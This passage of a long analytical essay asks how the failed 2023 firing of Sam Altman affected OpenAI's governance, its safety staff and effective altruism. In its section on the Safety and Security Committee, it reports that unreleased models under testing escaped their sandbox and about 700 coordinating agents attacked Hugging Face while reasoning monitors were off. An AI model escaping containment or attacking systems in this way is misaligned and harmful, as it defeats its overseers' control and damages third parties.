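The failed firing is to blame for Altman's stronger position only if he would not have gained it otherwise. In the week of the crisis, Mowshowitz argued that the directors had to either fire Altman or watch him finish taking over the company. On this view, the attempt did little harm because the board was about to lose its independence anyway.

Mowshowitz's main evidence is Altman's reaction to Toner's October 2023 paper. According to *OpenAI #12*, which draws on Keach Hagey's reporting for The Wall Street Journal, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board over the paper, though McCauley had not said so. Sutskever did at one point support asking Toner to leave, so the effort came fairly close to working. If she had left, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have been a majority of the five remaining members and could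 have filled the empty seats with people they liked.

Altman also had some influence over what the directors heard. By the same account, when Murati complained to Altman about his management, he brought OpenAI's head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board. If executives are afraid to talk to a board, it can lose its independence even if every director stays.

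Critics of this argument reply that the directors had options between dismissal and doing nothing. They could have called a meeting of all six directors and put their complaints to Altman, made his job conditional on specific changes, or removed him from the board while keeping him as chief executive. Most importantly, the four directors who dismissed him could probably have appointed three independent directors to the empty seats. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would then have held only three of nine votes, so Altman would not have had a majority even if Sutskever had changed sides.

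Mowshowitz thought this option unstable because Altman would have taken it as a vote of no confidence and fought back. Others added that new directors would not have weakened his hold on the staff, the investors and Microsoft. Altman would presumably have kept trying to win over the board.

Altman probably would have fought the appointment of a law professor and a retired regulator to the board, but he would have had a harder time winning. Hundreds of employees threatened to resign when the directors fired a popular chief executive without explanation. It's hard to imagine them doing so over two new members of a board that most of them rarely thought about. The employees' share sale would have been safe, and Microsoft would have had no reason to create a subsidiary so quickly. The main difficulty would have been persuading Sutskever, who wanted Altman gone and might not have settled for less.

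Altman's record also makes a takeover look less inevitable. Mowshowitz points out that the board once had nine members, five of them loyal to Altman even without counting Sutskever. Altman then let three allies leave without replacing them. Since he had let a safe majority lapse, he might not have rebuilt it quickly.

Even a deadlocked board would have constrained Altman. As long as Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted together, he needed Sutskever's vote for anything that required the board's approval, including a new corporate structure, and Sutskever trusted him less and less.

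A reasonable guess is that Altman had an even chance of getting a friendly board majority by the end of 2024 if nobody had tried to fire him. The failed firing removed three of his opponents from the board within a week. Staff loyalty and OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft predated the firing and would have protected him from dismissal anyway. But before November 2023 neither he nor the directors knew how strong that protection was, and a chief executive who is unsure whether his board can fire him has some reason to keep it informed.

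### What the charity kept in 2025

OpenAI's first plan for a new structure suggests how the new board used its authority. Ten months after the firing, Meyer and Goldman reported that under the plan, the business would no longer answer to the charity's board and the charity would become a minority shareholder. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would end the capped-profit structure. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it said that the charity would keep control after all.

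In the version that went through in October 2025, the charity holds special "Class N" shares as well as its 26% stake. These shares give its board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company needs the charity's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares with a vote on directors. When the directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only the mission, not the cost to shareholders. The charity must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to a material cut in its Class N rights.

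Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar condition requiring at least two of the charity's directors, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, to stay off the company's board.

| | November 2023 | After the 2025 recapitalisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The charity's board could do it directly | The charity appoints and can remove the company's directors, who can dismiss him |
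| Stopping a release | The charity's board had no regular procedure | The Safety and Security Committee can halt it |
| Priority of the mission | Ahead of profit in every decision | The only consideration on safety; one of several elsewhere |
| State supervision | General authority over charities | The same authority, plus written commitments and advance notice |

Critics disagree about how much of this is real. Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by lawyers and AI policy advocates, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the result contradicted the charity's mission but was "a substantial improvement" on the first plan. Mowshowitz was harsher in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, comparing the outcome to talking a mugger down to half your money and calling it a gain.

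The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic named Weissman, who called the charity's control "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. The firing was the clearest attempt to do so, and its failure supports his argument.

Some restructuring was likely under any board, but one that included Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo would probably have rejected the 2024 plan, since those directors had voted to fire Altman partly for resisting their oversight. The board that replaced theirs was prepared to give up the charity's control of the company, and the charity kept control only after two state officials intervened. This is the strongest evidence that the failed firing weakened the charity, and it remains fairly strong even if Altman might have won a board majority some other way.

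### The committee that can stop a release

Altman has lost some freedom over releases. He sat on the Safety and Security Committee when the board created it in May 2024 but left that September, when it became independent under Kolter. California's memorandum confirms that the committee can order changes to a model or halt its release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. It had also held up other models by asking for more information, and he said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), which audited OpenAI's compliance with the two states' conditions, found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. Still, two formal delays are more than the old directors are known to have achieved in the same area.

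The committee is also thinly staffed for its job. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the charity employs anyone to help them oversee the company. By September 2026 the charity still had no chief executive of its own. Taylor, the charity's chairman, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the charity is a "grantmaking organization", a strange description given that the charity's committee can overrule the company on safety.

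The largest test so far came in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models under evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. According to the audit, about 1,200 AI agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack.

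OpenAI had received several warnings. On 27 June, its responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the cyber tests three days later. The company's monitors, which check models' reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack.

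Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier incidents. The power to halt releases helps little when the damage happens during testing. The committee also has authority to review safety practices in development, but it can use that authority only if the company tells its members what is happening. The old directors had the same problem with Altman, and the recapitalisation has only partly fixed it. Kolter now has a right to attend the company's board meetings and receive the board's papers, which will help if managers report their problems to that board.

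Paul Christiano, the other director who sits only on the charity's board, also joined the committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

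In 2023 Altman tried to get Toner off the board over much milder comments in an academic paper. If he had completely controlled the board, OpenAI probably would not have appointed Christiano. But the two states had required such an appointment, and OpenAI made it about seven weeks before the deadline.

### What a share listing could change

OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June 2026. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported that the company had not decided on the timing and thought some of its plans would be easier to carry out while private. In July OpenAI appointed two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both the company's board and the charity's. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connected the appointments to a possible listing in 2027. Not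 For Private Gain pointed out that both banks are prominent OpenAI customers, which could create conflicts of interest.

A listing could affect Altman's control, depending on what happens to the Class N shares. If they survive unchanged, public shareholders will own much of the company but will not be able to elect its directors. Altman would then answer to a board chosen by the charity's directors, most of whom also sit on that board. Investors could complain or sell their shares but could not replace him. This is close to what OpenAI's founders wanted, except that it relies on the charity's directors being willing to act against the company's management.

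If the listing weakens the Class N shares, the charity will lose the main power it kept in 2025. The charity's board would have to consent first, and California's attorney general would get three weeks' notice and could hire experts at the charity's expense to review the change. The memorandum does not explicitly give him a veto, though he could go to court. By September 2026, OpenAI had not said publicly whether the charity's rights and the committee's approval power would continue after a listing, and Not For Private Gain asked it to do so.

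### OpenAI's conduct in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice after the Hugging Face attack, which counts against the prediction that Altman would use his stronger position to remove every restraint on development. In August 2026 the company paused some training and evaluation because its next model, Astra, was approaching a "critical" level of hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It again stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

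In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) place assessors inside the company. At the end of that month Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

Stopping large training runs is expensive and delays work, and OpenAI did it while it was losing ground to Google and Anthropic. A successor chosen by the old board might not have done more under the same pressure. Supporters of Altman's return can fairly say that he has done several things the directors who fired him would have welcomed.

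The critics' best reply is that OpenAI did not update its Preparedness Framework, its published policy for deciding when a model is safe enough, in time for Astra. OpenAI had promised to add safeguards for "critical" models before any model reached that level. But the framework had not changed since April 2025 when Astra reached it, so OpenAI had to work out the safeguards as it went along, according to Not For Private Gain. The audit also criticised a second document from May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, which leaves out some of the stricter promises. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this weaker version, but the stricter promises remain voluntary. One OpenAI employee also admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while" before the attack on Hugging Face.

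The proposed limits have cost OpenAI nothing so far, because they depend on other companies agreeing.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is better evidence of Altman's intentions than of limits on his power, because if he can decide to pause training, he can also decide to resume it. The committee's two formal delays are stronger evidence of limits, because the committee could have insisted on them. The outside assessors may become a useful check of another kind, although OpenAI can remove confidential material from their reports and ask them to delay publication. In 2023 the directors relied on evidence from two unhappy executives, who both changed sides within days. Assessors who work for other organisations and can publish their findings would be much harder to win over that quickly.

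## Whether the failed firing led to the later safety departures

Nearly half of OpenAI's long-term safety researchers left within about nine months of Altman's return, and more safety staff resigned or lost their jobs in 2026. People who regret that the firing failed often attribute these losses partly to its failure. The timing fits, but OpenAI had already lost safety-minded researchers before 2023, and Anthropic has lost some since, though no one tried to remove its chief executive. Some of those who left OpenAI after the failed firing would probably have left anyway.

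### Who left, and when

These were the best-known safety departures of 2024.

| Month | Who left | Work at OpenAI | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Research on AI governance | Public warnings about AI risk |
| May | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-led the Superalignment team | Founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence |
| May | Jan Leike | Co-led the Superalignment team | Anthropic |
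| August | John Schulman | Co-founder, took over Leike's role | Anthropic, then Murati's company |
| October | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on AGI readiness | Policy research in the nonprofit sector |

When Sutskever formally left OpenAI in May, he had not returned to work since the crisis, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Leike announced his resignation the same week. OpenAI then told the rest of the Superalignment team, about 25 people, that it was closing the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. At least six safety researchers from other teams had also left in the preceding months.

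Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage left in October 2024. He had been at OpenAI for more than six years, and the company disbanded the AGI Readiness team when he left. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, left soon afterwards. She told colleagues that, with Brundage and the team gone, she could pursue OpenAI's mission better from outside the company.

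The estimate that nearly half had gone comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI and about 16 remained in August 2024. That means about 14 had left, or 47%. He made the estimate four months after he resigned from OpenAI, and it excludes staff who worked on the safety of its current products. OpenAI replied to Goldman but gave no figure of its own. The article names 11 people who had left, including Kokotajlo, so a total of 14 is plausible.

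OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote its aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Its leader was Joshua Achiam, who had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 to do safety research. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company disbanded the team in early 2026 and reassigned its seven members. Achiam became "chief futurist" and had left by mid-August. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists three other departures around that time: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year.

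In October 2026 David Robinson announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic. He had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The researchers deny that this was the real reason.

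### Sutskever and the cost of taking part

If the failed firing had driven people out because of their part in it, few would have left, and they would have gone quickly. That explanation fits Sutskever very well. Some reports said he went on leading the Superalignment team remotely, but Kahn's sources said that after the crisis he had no access to its work and did not direct it. OpenAI's lawyer told the court in May 2026 that Sutskever had been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the crisis, although they had tried to repair the relationship, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

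Sutskever gave a much blander reason for leaving. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* quotes his deposition, in which he said he had "a big new vision" that "felt more suitable for a new company". Investors believed in the vision enough to put more than $3 billion into Safe Superintelligence at a $32 billion valuation. But the chief scientist of the leading AI lab could normally have pursued a big idea there. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, which gave him a reason not to criticise the company more than he had to.

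The failed firing was therefore the main cause of Sutskever's departure, though perhaps not the only one. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so the two might not have worked together much longer anyway.

Nobody else in the table took part in the firing. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, stayed for another ten months and ran technology and products rather than safety research. Retaliation or embarrassment over the vote explains only one of the 14 or so departures that Kokotajlo counted. But Sutskever's departure also affected the people he left behind, because he had been the one who argued for their computing power.

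### The promise of 20% of computing power

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Training and testing models takes many expensive chips, so a safety team's share of them largely determines which experiments it can run.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody at OpenAI told the team how to calculate the promised 20% of computing power. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work agreed that it never got close to 20%. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. That would have been consistent with the promise only if OpenAI had planned to provide nearly all of the computing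 power at the end of the four years, but it closed the team after ten months.

OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews. Kahn's sources said managers routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of computing capacity prevented its more ambitious work.

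If disputes like this drove people out, the complaints should have begun before November 2023, and most of those who left should have come from teams whose work didn't lead to products. Most of the people who left in 2024 did come from such teams. Kahn's sources disagree about the timing. Five said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the crisis, while one said the team had been short of it from the start.

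Both accounts could be true if the team was always short of computing power and the shortage then got worse. The sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power, and from November he was no longer there to make them. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their equity, so nobody can check how much each of them knew. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, writing that "over the past few months" his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power.

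In a passage quoted by OODA Loop, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" before reaching "a breaking point". He did not say that the disagreement began with the firing. Most likely, it was older than the crisis, and Sutskever's absence made it impossible to settle. If so, the failed firing caused Leike to leave when he did, but he might well have left later without it.

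Altman may not have been the only executive to blame for refusing the team's requests. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the research vice president, usually delivered the refusals and that Murati helped make the decisions. The directors had chosen Murati to replace Altman, so OpenAI under her might not have given the team much more, at least without an order from the board.

### Lost trust

Loss of trust in OpenAI's leaders would have led people to leave more slowly, one at a time as each reached a limit, including people who needed little computing power for their own work. Kokotajlo is the clearest example. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly. In the interview with Goldman he described the exits as "people sort of individually giving up".

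Kokotajlo said that his concerns about OpenAI's culture began before the board crisis and that he had already started to think about leaving. When the safety-focused directors lost their seats, he said, "that sort of sealed the deal". He thought Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since then, though he admitted that he couldn't see what was happening behind the scenes. Without the failed firing, he might have stayed for another few months or years.

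Another complaint concerned freedom to publish. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. Brundage also said he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence, but he left on good terms, and OpenAI offered to support his new work. Neither man tied this complaint to the directors' vote. It seems to have come from OpenAI's growth into a large company with products and a reputation to protect.

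One former employee later wrote that distrust of the leadership was a significant factor in their decision to leave, but that bad safety policies were not. A new chief executive could have restored trust quickly, but a dispute about priorities would have resumed at the next budget review.

Public statements by people who left OpenAI before the summer of 2024 understate how many were unhappy. The company's exit agreements barred leavers from criticising it, and staff understood that they could lose equity they had already earned if they broke the terms or refused to sign. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Altman said in May 2024 that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. A researcher who left quietly that spring may have been content, or may have kept quiet to protect equity worth several million dollars.

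### An open market for researchers

Some people may have left simply because other companies offered them better jobs. If so, staff would have left from every part of OpenAI, the timing would have depended more on money than on the crisis, and researchers would have moved both to and from OpenAI.

Much of this did happen. Schulman went to Anthropic in August 2024 and then to Murati's company, Thinking Machines, in February 2025. He said he was leaving OpenAI to focus on alignment research, not because the company had failed to support it. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two of Thinking Machines' co-founders, returned to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Murati told her staff she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", while OpenAI said he had told her he was thinking of leaving. OpenAI also hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic in early 2026.

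The departures of summer 2026 look partly like an ordinary change of management before a share listing. Denise Dresser, who ran OpenAI's revenue organisation, and Brad Lightcap left in the same weeks as the safety leaders.

But the job market does not explain why so many of OpenAI's long-term safety staff left at once. At ordinary rates of turnover, a group would take two or three years to lose 47% of its members, but this one did so in nine months. Brundage and Kokotajlo did not go to competitors, and Kokotajlo risked a large sum by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. The market did make leaving easier for people who already wanted to go. In 2019 a researcher unhappy with OpenAI had few places to do similar work, but by 2024 Anthropic had plenty of jobs for alignment researchers.

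### Departures that no firing caused

People had left OpenAI over similar concerns before the firing, which is the best reason to doubt that its failure was the main cause of the later departures. Dario Amodei left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, including Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy work, and Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3. ABC15 reports that the founders cited concerns about governance. In 2024, Kokotajlo and Leike made much the same complaints as Amodei had.

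Some of the personal quarrels were similar too. In his memo, Sutskever blamed Altman for a conflict between Daniela Amodei and Murati that began before the Amodeis left, though the account came from Murati, who was a party to the conflict. Still, OpenAI under Altman had lost a group of safety-minded people three years before the board acted.

Departures from Anthropic help test whether the failed firing led to those at OpenAI. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that the "world is in peril". Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that his worries went well beyond AI and that he was proud of his work there. In September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a much more direct attack on both companies. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity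 vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

So people leave AI companies over safety even when the chief executive has a good reputation for it and isn't in conflict with the board. But Anthropic has had far fewer such departures than OpenAI. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Anthropic had largely avoided such public rebukes, most of which had been aimed at OpenAI. The failed firing is one possible reason people left OpenAI faster.

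This comparison probably makes Anthropic look better than it should. Worried researchers at OpenAI could move to Anthropic and continue the same work, but those at Anthropic have nowhere obviously safer to go. Coxon left the industry altogether, which is a harder decision than changing employers. Some people still at Anthropic would presumably have resigned if a more cautious competitor existed.

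A reasonable guess is that the failed firing pushed out Sutskever and led four or five others, including Leike and Kokotajlo, to leave sooner. The other eight or so in Kokotajlo's count would probably have left by the end of 2025 anyway, because of OpenAI's priorities and the good jobs available elsewhere.

### The 2026 exits are a separate matter

The link to 2023 is much weaker for the people who left in 2026. Robinson joined OpenAI in the spring of 2023 and stayed for almost three years after the firing. In passages quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he objected to OpenAI's method of trial and error, which he wrote "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of nuclear plants. OpenAI had released products by trial and error since before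 the firing, and Murati also defends the approach.

Two of the three dismissed researchers, Korbak and Balesni, were still working for other organisations in mid-2025, so they could not have been reacting to the events of 2023 as OpenAI employees. OpenAI's ability to recruit well-known safety researchers so long after the Superalignment team closed counts slightly in its favour.

Their dismissals are still worrying. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes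 OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the researchers had disclosed.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company may need to dismiss people who leak secrets, but it may also use secrecy rules as a pretext to dismiss people who embarrass it. If the nonprofit board had won in 2023, its directors might have demanded to see the evidence before managers dismissed safety researchers in a case like this, but only if those directors were still in place three years later.

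### Who would have stayed if the firing had held

Safety staff did not side with the board as a group in November 2023. Leike, who ran the Superalignment team with Sutskever, wrote on the Monday of the crisis that he thought the directors should resign. Nearly all the staff signed the letter to the board, so many safety researchers must have signed it. Their disillusionment with Altman mostly came later, or at least they voiced it later. If the firing had held, it would at first have upset many of the safety staff it was supposed to help.

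OpenAI would have had the best chance of keeping its safety staff if it had kept most of its employees under a new chief executive. Sutskever would have remained chief scientist and a director, and could have pressed for computing power for the safety team from a stronger position. Kokotajlo would have had less reason to leave, since the directors he trusted would still have been there. Leike might have stayed for the research once he had heard the board's reasons. Of the 14 who left by August 2024, perhaps eight or nine would have stayed through that year.

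Those who stayed might not have gotten the chips they wanted. Murati had been turning down their requests, and Shear would have depended on Microsoft for computing power. A promise of 20% would also have meant fewer chips at a company that was buying less computing power.

If the firing had held and OpenAI had broken apart, its safety staff would have left sooner than they did, many for Anthropic in December 2023 instead of the following summer. The 2024 departures are therefore a reason to wish the firing had held only if the new chief executive could have kept the company together, which was far from the most likely result.

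The departures are a stronger reason to think the board should not have tried to fire Altman than to think the firing should have held. If the directors had never fired him, Sutskever would still have been at work in the spring of 2024, and the Superalignment team would probably have survived that year with somewhat more computing power. Sutskever and Altman might have fallen out later, but another year of the team's work would still have been worth more than anything its members gained from the failed firing.

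### Whether leaving helped or harmed safety

Much of the research went on elsewhere. Leike continued alignment research at Anthropic, where he did not have to compete for chips with the team building ChatGPT. According to Kokotajlo, some members of the dissolved Superalignment team moved to other OpenAI groups that allowed similar work. Considering only the research, the moves may have been a small gain, since a safety researcher with enough computing power and a sympathetic manager gets more done than one who has to keep asking for computing power.

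OpenAI lost these safety staff while it had more users than any other AI company. Kokotajlo said that those focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized", and warned that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most of its staff think and on their incentives. When the people who worry most leave, the remaining majority hears fewer objections. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have reacted faster when its agents started misbehaving in the summer of 2026 if it had kept these people, but it would have had more staff whose instinct was to stop the tests.

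Leike seems to have understood this downside. He ended his resignation message by urging the people who stayed to bring about the cultural change OpenAI needed (Goldman, 2024).

His move and others like it also strengthened Anthropic as a competitor. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His reply shows that, two years later, moving researchers to Anthropic had not been enough to make AI safe.

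Former employees' public criticism had one quick success. After Vox reported the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements, the company said it would fix its paperwork and invited former employees to have their agreements changed. This made it easier for people who left later to say what they thought.

Their effect on politics was much weaker. Leike's posts drew 6.1 million views, and politicians mostly ignored them. Coxon's resignation passed 100 million views within days, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg (2026) compared the two in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* and found that the argument had hardly changed but public opinion had, because by September 2026 most Americans opposed rapid data centre construction and had a reason to dislike the industry. He also warned that a message can spread mainly because people keep seeing it, so a large audience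 does not make it truer.

*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk, which grew further when AI companies' chief executives called for a slowdown. The earlier OpenAI resignations probably contributed a little by making the warning familiar. But the change in public opinion came almost three years after the failed firing and had a lot to do with electricity bills, so it would be a stretch to credit the firing with it.

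Employees who stayed may have achieved more than those who resigned, since a company can replace one researcher more easily than a thousand employees. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for slowing down automated AI development. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response, though the hacking incidents must have mattered at least as much.

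That kind of pressure works only if staff can speak without losing their jobs. Balesni, Wang and Korbak wrote that OpenAI's handling of their dismissals had chilled a culture that encouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, outside assessors will learn less from OpenAI's staff, no matter how many worried employees stay.

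## Whether the failed firing discredited safety-minded boards

Besides the four directors, some commentators that week blamed effective altruism, the movement that Toner and McCauley had ties to. Others blamed the idea of a company board with a duty to humanity, or the belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Most critics attacked all of these at once. Effective altruism and worry about AI risk have since recovered most of what they lost, if they lost anything, but boards like OpenAI's have not.

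### Effective altruism

Effective altruism was already in trouble. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors, had collapsed in November 2022. After Altman's firing, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, pointed out that this was the second November in a row in which a star start-up with a founder named Sam had fallen into crisis.

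Vinod Khosla, who describes himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote in an opinion piece for The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He stood to lose a great deal of money if OpenAI fell apart. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, wrote to his staff that people who think they are uniquely qualified to save humanity "tend to be willing to take extreme actions". Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cohere’s CEO Slams Effective Altruism in Wake of OpenAI Drama* (2023) reported that the same letter criticised rivals for taking cloud providers' money with strings attached, so it was partly a sales pitch.

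Much of the coverage exaggerated effective altruism's part in the firing. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* blamed an ideology that every director who voted for the firing seemed to share. Before the firing, an OpenAI spokesman had claimed that no director was an effective altruist. Both were wrong. Lovely, in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, found that only Toner and McCauley had deep ties to the movement, and none of the long-time effective altruists he asked counted D'Angelo as one of them. The movement took most of the blame, though Sutskever, who had done more than anyone to bring about the firing, was outside it and worried about AI for his own reasons.

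Few Americans know of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities, a research group with close links to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults in early 2025. In the survey, 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. After checking people's explanations, the researchers estimated that only 1% to 2% really knew of the movement. Among people who did, 65% to 70% liked it and 20% to 28% did not. Those who had also heard of FTX rated the movement clearly lower.

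The survey did not ask about the firing, and its first round took place in the summer of 2024, so it cannot show whether the movement's public reputation fell in the months after November 2023. Its results do make a large fall unlikely, because almost nobody surveyed had heard of the movement.

*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reported that effective altruists rated their satisfaction with the community at 6.77 out of 10 in the weeks after the firing, slightly below 6.99 at the end of 2022. But respondents remembered feeling worse just after FTX collapsed than they did when surveyed, so the firing probably harmed the movement less than FTX's collapse had. Participation in the Centre for Effective Altruism's events and courses fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20% to 25% in 2025.

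The damage was probably greater in Silicon Valley, where a reputation can decide who gets a board seat, but nobody has measured it. One piece of evidence against this is that Zach Robinson, one of the first trustees of the trust that appoints directors at Anthropic, became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2024 and remained a trustee.

### What effective altruists thought they had got wrong

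People inside the movement argued about strategy. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of causes that effective altruists favour, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 in a deal that brought Karnofsky onto the board. Critics said this had lent OpenAI credibility and helped it to recruit, when nobody had good reason to trust Altman that far. People who might have criticised the company in public mostly kept quiet to protect goodwill, which they lost when the directors attacked Altman without warning. On this view, the movement should have stayed outside the company, criticised it openly and pushed for regulation.

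Others replied that Altman had co-founded the company, voted for its directors and designed their power to dismiss him, so they could do little once he wanted that power back. This is a good account of why the board was weak, but it does not excuse the directors' tactics. They could have filled the three empty seats or prepared an explanation of the firing without his permission.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has put millions into AI start-ups and charities linked to effective altruism (EA). He said the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them.

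Some effective altruists distrusted any quick lesson from the failed firing because people had drawn the opposite lesson from FTX. After FTX collapsed, people told them to call out a deceptive chief executive early, even without conclusive proof, and to insist on strong boards. After the OpenAI firing failed, people told them not to accuse a popular chief executive without conclusive proof, and not to let a board cause disruption. Someone who had fully absorbed the FTX lessons might well have voted to fire Altman. The sensible response is to change one's mind only a little after each case, though that leaves open how much proof a board needs.

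By 2026, parts of the movement were telling the story of the firing with some confidence. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice based on effective altruist ideas, released a video that treats the firing as a public test of OpenAI's checks on power that went badly. The video was meant to make viewers think about who holds AI companies to account, not to apologise for the directors.

### Boards that answer to a mission

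A week before the firing, Brad Smith of Microsoft cited OpenAI's structure as a reason to trust it. According to The Economist's *Non-profit motives* (2023), he asked a conference in Paris whether people would have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a company controlled by one person, a dig at Mark Zuckerberg's Meta. Eight days later, Smith sent Nadella the plan for Microsoft RAI Inc. According to the article, the crisis had made nonprofit arrangements look "rather less attractive".

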